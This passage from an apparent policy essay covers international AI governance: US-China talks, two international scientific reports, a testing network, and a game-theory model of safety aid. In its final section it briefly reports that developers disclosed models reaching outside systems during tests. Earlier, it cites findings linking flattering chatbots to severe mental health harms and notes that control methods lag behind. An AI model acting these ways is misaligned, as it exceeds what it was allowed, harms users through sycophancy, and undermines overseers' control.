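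But some of GCSP's evidence concerns companies and laboratories rather than states. The Emirati framework belongs to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and one of the Chinese frameworks belongs to the Shanghai AI Lab, which wrote it with the consultancy Concordia. Neither shows that a government would accept inspection by another country or delay a profitable model. California's law is weak evidence of the US federal government's position, since Trump is trying to stop states from regulating AI.

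The two largest developer states also disagree about where the danger comes from. In the interview where he described the agreement on military AI, Bessent said American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The chip restrictions came three days before the presidents met. EconoTimes notes that Bessent included pre-release checks and human authority over important decisions in the expected agenda for November, while China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither.

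The American government has also avoided multilateral commitments. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as a way to real sovereignty. The G20 adopted a text on AI in North Carolina in September 2026, while the United States held the presidency. The text's opening, published in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), is about productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

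The two sides have therefore converged on the list of dangers and on a few modest steps that threaten neither side's lead, such as warning each other about accidents, but not yet on verification. The Brookings participants doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving downloadable models or reports of AI risks in finance. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

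### Two scientific reports

Governments without their own testers can draw on two international reviews of the evidence. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on February 3, 2026. More than 100 experts wrote it, advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but not this one.

The UN's review is newer and has a wider mandate. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. China and most European countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July.

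Both reports note that evidence about a new danger takes time to gather, so governments that wait for it may act too late, while those that act early may choose the wrong remedy. The UN panel adds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Alongside these frontier risks, it covers a near-term danger, linking chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health harms.

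Neither report settles how large the frontier risks are. The 2026 safety report found that AI can give laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot failed experiments, but that practical barriers make it very uncertain how much this increases the actual danger from biological weapons. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Governments that prefer to spend on clinics and governments that want to test models can both cite these findings.

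The agreement between the safety report and the UN panel is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both bodies also avoid recommending policies. The UN co-chairs said that recommendations would politicize their evidence, and they are probably right, since a panel that told the US government to license AI developers would lose what US cooperation it has.

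### Help with testing

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is the main group for sharing test methods. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member, and neither is the UAE, despite its very high AI use.

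Kenya is the network's only founding member with low AI use. Membership has brought it some practical benefit, because in 2025 the network tested how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Tests in English alone would miss weaknesses in those languages. However, the network can't make a developer hand over a model, and joining it doesn't give a country a laboratory.

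Other offers are less developed. At the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and their capacity for evaluating models. That month about 44 leaders, including the presidents or prime ministers of Rwanda, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, held the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

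American help mostly aims to get countries to use American AI. The US Peace Corps plans to send volunteers abroad to support AI projects and "identify where AI procurements would be most impactful", according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. A teacher in Zambia may get a good tutoring program this way, but the Zambian government will not gain anyone who can check it. No large program yet pays user states to adopt frontier-risk measures.

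### Paying for safety

Aid of that kind could work if both sides gain. Suppose a developer state wants a user state to monitor its own data centres for dangerous training runs. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the measure is worth 2 to the user state but costs it 3 in staff, equipment and lost business, so it declines. If the developer state offers aid worth 2, the user state gains 1 by accepting. The developer state gains only if the measure is worth more than 2 to it, and the table assumes a value of 5.

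| Outcome | User state | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 0 |
| Measure without aid | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 |
| Measure with aid of 2 | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Donor pays, user state breaks its promise | 2 | −2 |

The donor could offer less. Any amount above 1 makes the user state better off, so a deal is possible whenever the donor values the measure at more than 1. The user state will hold out for more if it knows how much the donor wants the measure. A user state that values the measure at 4 would adopt it without aid, but once aid is available it has a reason to claim that it gains only 2.

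Free-riding becomes a problem when several donors benefit. Suppose five rich states each value the measure at 1.5, and it requires aid of 2. Their combined benefit is 7.5, but none will pay the full amount alone. If they split the bill, each pays 0.4 and gains 1.1, while a state that stays out and lets the other four pay gains the full 1.5. Two donors could still cover the aid at 1 each and gain 0.5 each, so the deal may survive some free-riding, but every state would prefer that others pay. A threat to cancel unless all five contribute would help only if the free-rider believed it, and the other four would still gain by going ahead.

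Holdouts among the user states are a worse problem. Suppose that developers can move a dangerous training run to any country without monitoring, and ten countries have suitable data centres. The donor then gets its benefit of 5 only if all ten join, but giving each just over 1 in aid would cost more than 10, so no deal is worthwhile. The same measure can therefore be worth funding when the danger is confined to one place but not when it can move.

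A user state that takes the aid and does nothing ends up with 2 instead of 1. If the donor pays afterwards, the donor is the one tempted to cheat, because it can benefit from the measure and keep its money, leaving the user state with a loss of 1. Yearly payments help both sides trust each other. If the donor pays each year and stops after a breach, the user state gets 1 a year by complying or 2 once by cheating. If the programme has a chance p of continuing from one year to the next, complying brings an expected total of 1/(1 − p), which exceeds 2 when p is above one half.

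That assumes the donor always notices. If it detects a breach with chance q each year, a cheat collects 2 a year until someone catches it, and honesty pays only if

p > 1/(1 + q)

With a 50% chance of detection, p must exceed about 67%, and with a 25% chance, it must exceed 80%. Inspectors can check the chips and power use of a large data centre fairly easily, so aid should work better for commitments about data centres than for a promise to pursue criminals who misuse downloaded models.

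The chance that a programme continues may also be low. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025 and reversed its chip export rules within months of issuing them. A ministry in Nairobi would have good reason to doubt any American promise that lasts longer than a presidential term. Aid in kind reduces this danger for both sides. If the donor trains inspectors and supplies testing software, the user state's cost might fall from 3 to 1, and it would gain 1 from the measure without receiving money it could divert. It would also keep the trained staff if the donor withdrew.

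### What rising AI use would change

If the exposure explanation is right, wider AI use will lead governments to give near-term harms higher priority, but frontier risks will not gain priority until something goes visibly wrong. Some evidence supports the second prediction. The six companies signed the White House accord after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases of their models reaching outside systems during tests. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Those failures came from laboratories, though, and would have happened however many Americans used chatbots. On this account, an agreement on frontier risks would depend on accidents and on whether governments hear about them.

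The capacity explanation gives more reason for optimism about user states. Much of the cost of 3 in the bargaining example would come from missing skills, so training and shared testing could reduce it. Countries could then join one by one as they became able to, starting with those that already have a data-protection authority or a cybersecurity agency. But a lack of staff doesn't explain why the United States, which can call on both the National Security Agency and CAISI, rules out compulsory testing. Capacity-building can help more countries join an agreement between developer states, but it can't bring that agreement about.

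Under the interest explanation, the most likely agreements are narrow ones that do not restrict the race for better models. The alert channel, the understanding on military decisions, and the protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists that Bessent announced in May 2026 all fit this prediction, as does the absence of any shared limit on model capability. User states would join whichever group offered them the most, and some already want assured access to American models more than protection from them. The narrow agreements could also end quickly if one side thought it was falling behind.

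Rising adoption alone would probably not bring agreement under any of the three explanations. AI use in the United States rose from 26.3% to 33.0% in the year to mid-2026, but at the end of that period Trump ruled out compulsory licences. Wider use also makes restrictions more costly, because more companies and voters depend on the models that a rule might delay. In the bargaining example, if greater use raised the user state's gain from 2 to 2.5 and its cost from 3 to 4, the state would care more about safety, but the donor would have to pay more than 1.5, instead of more than 1, to win it over.
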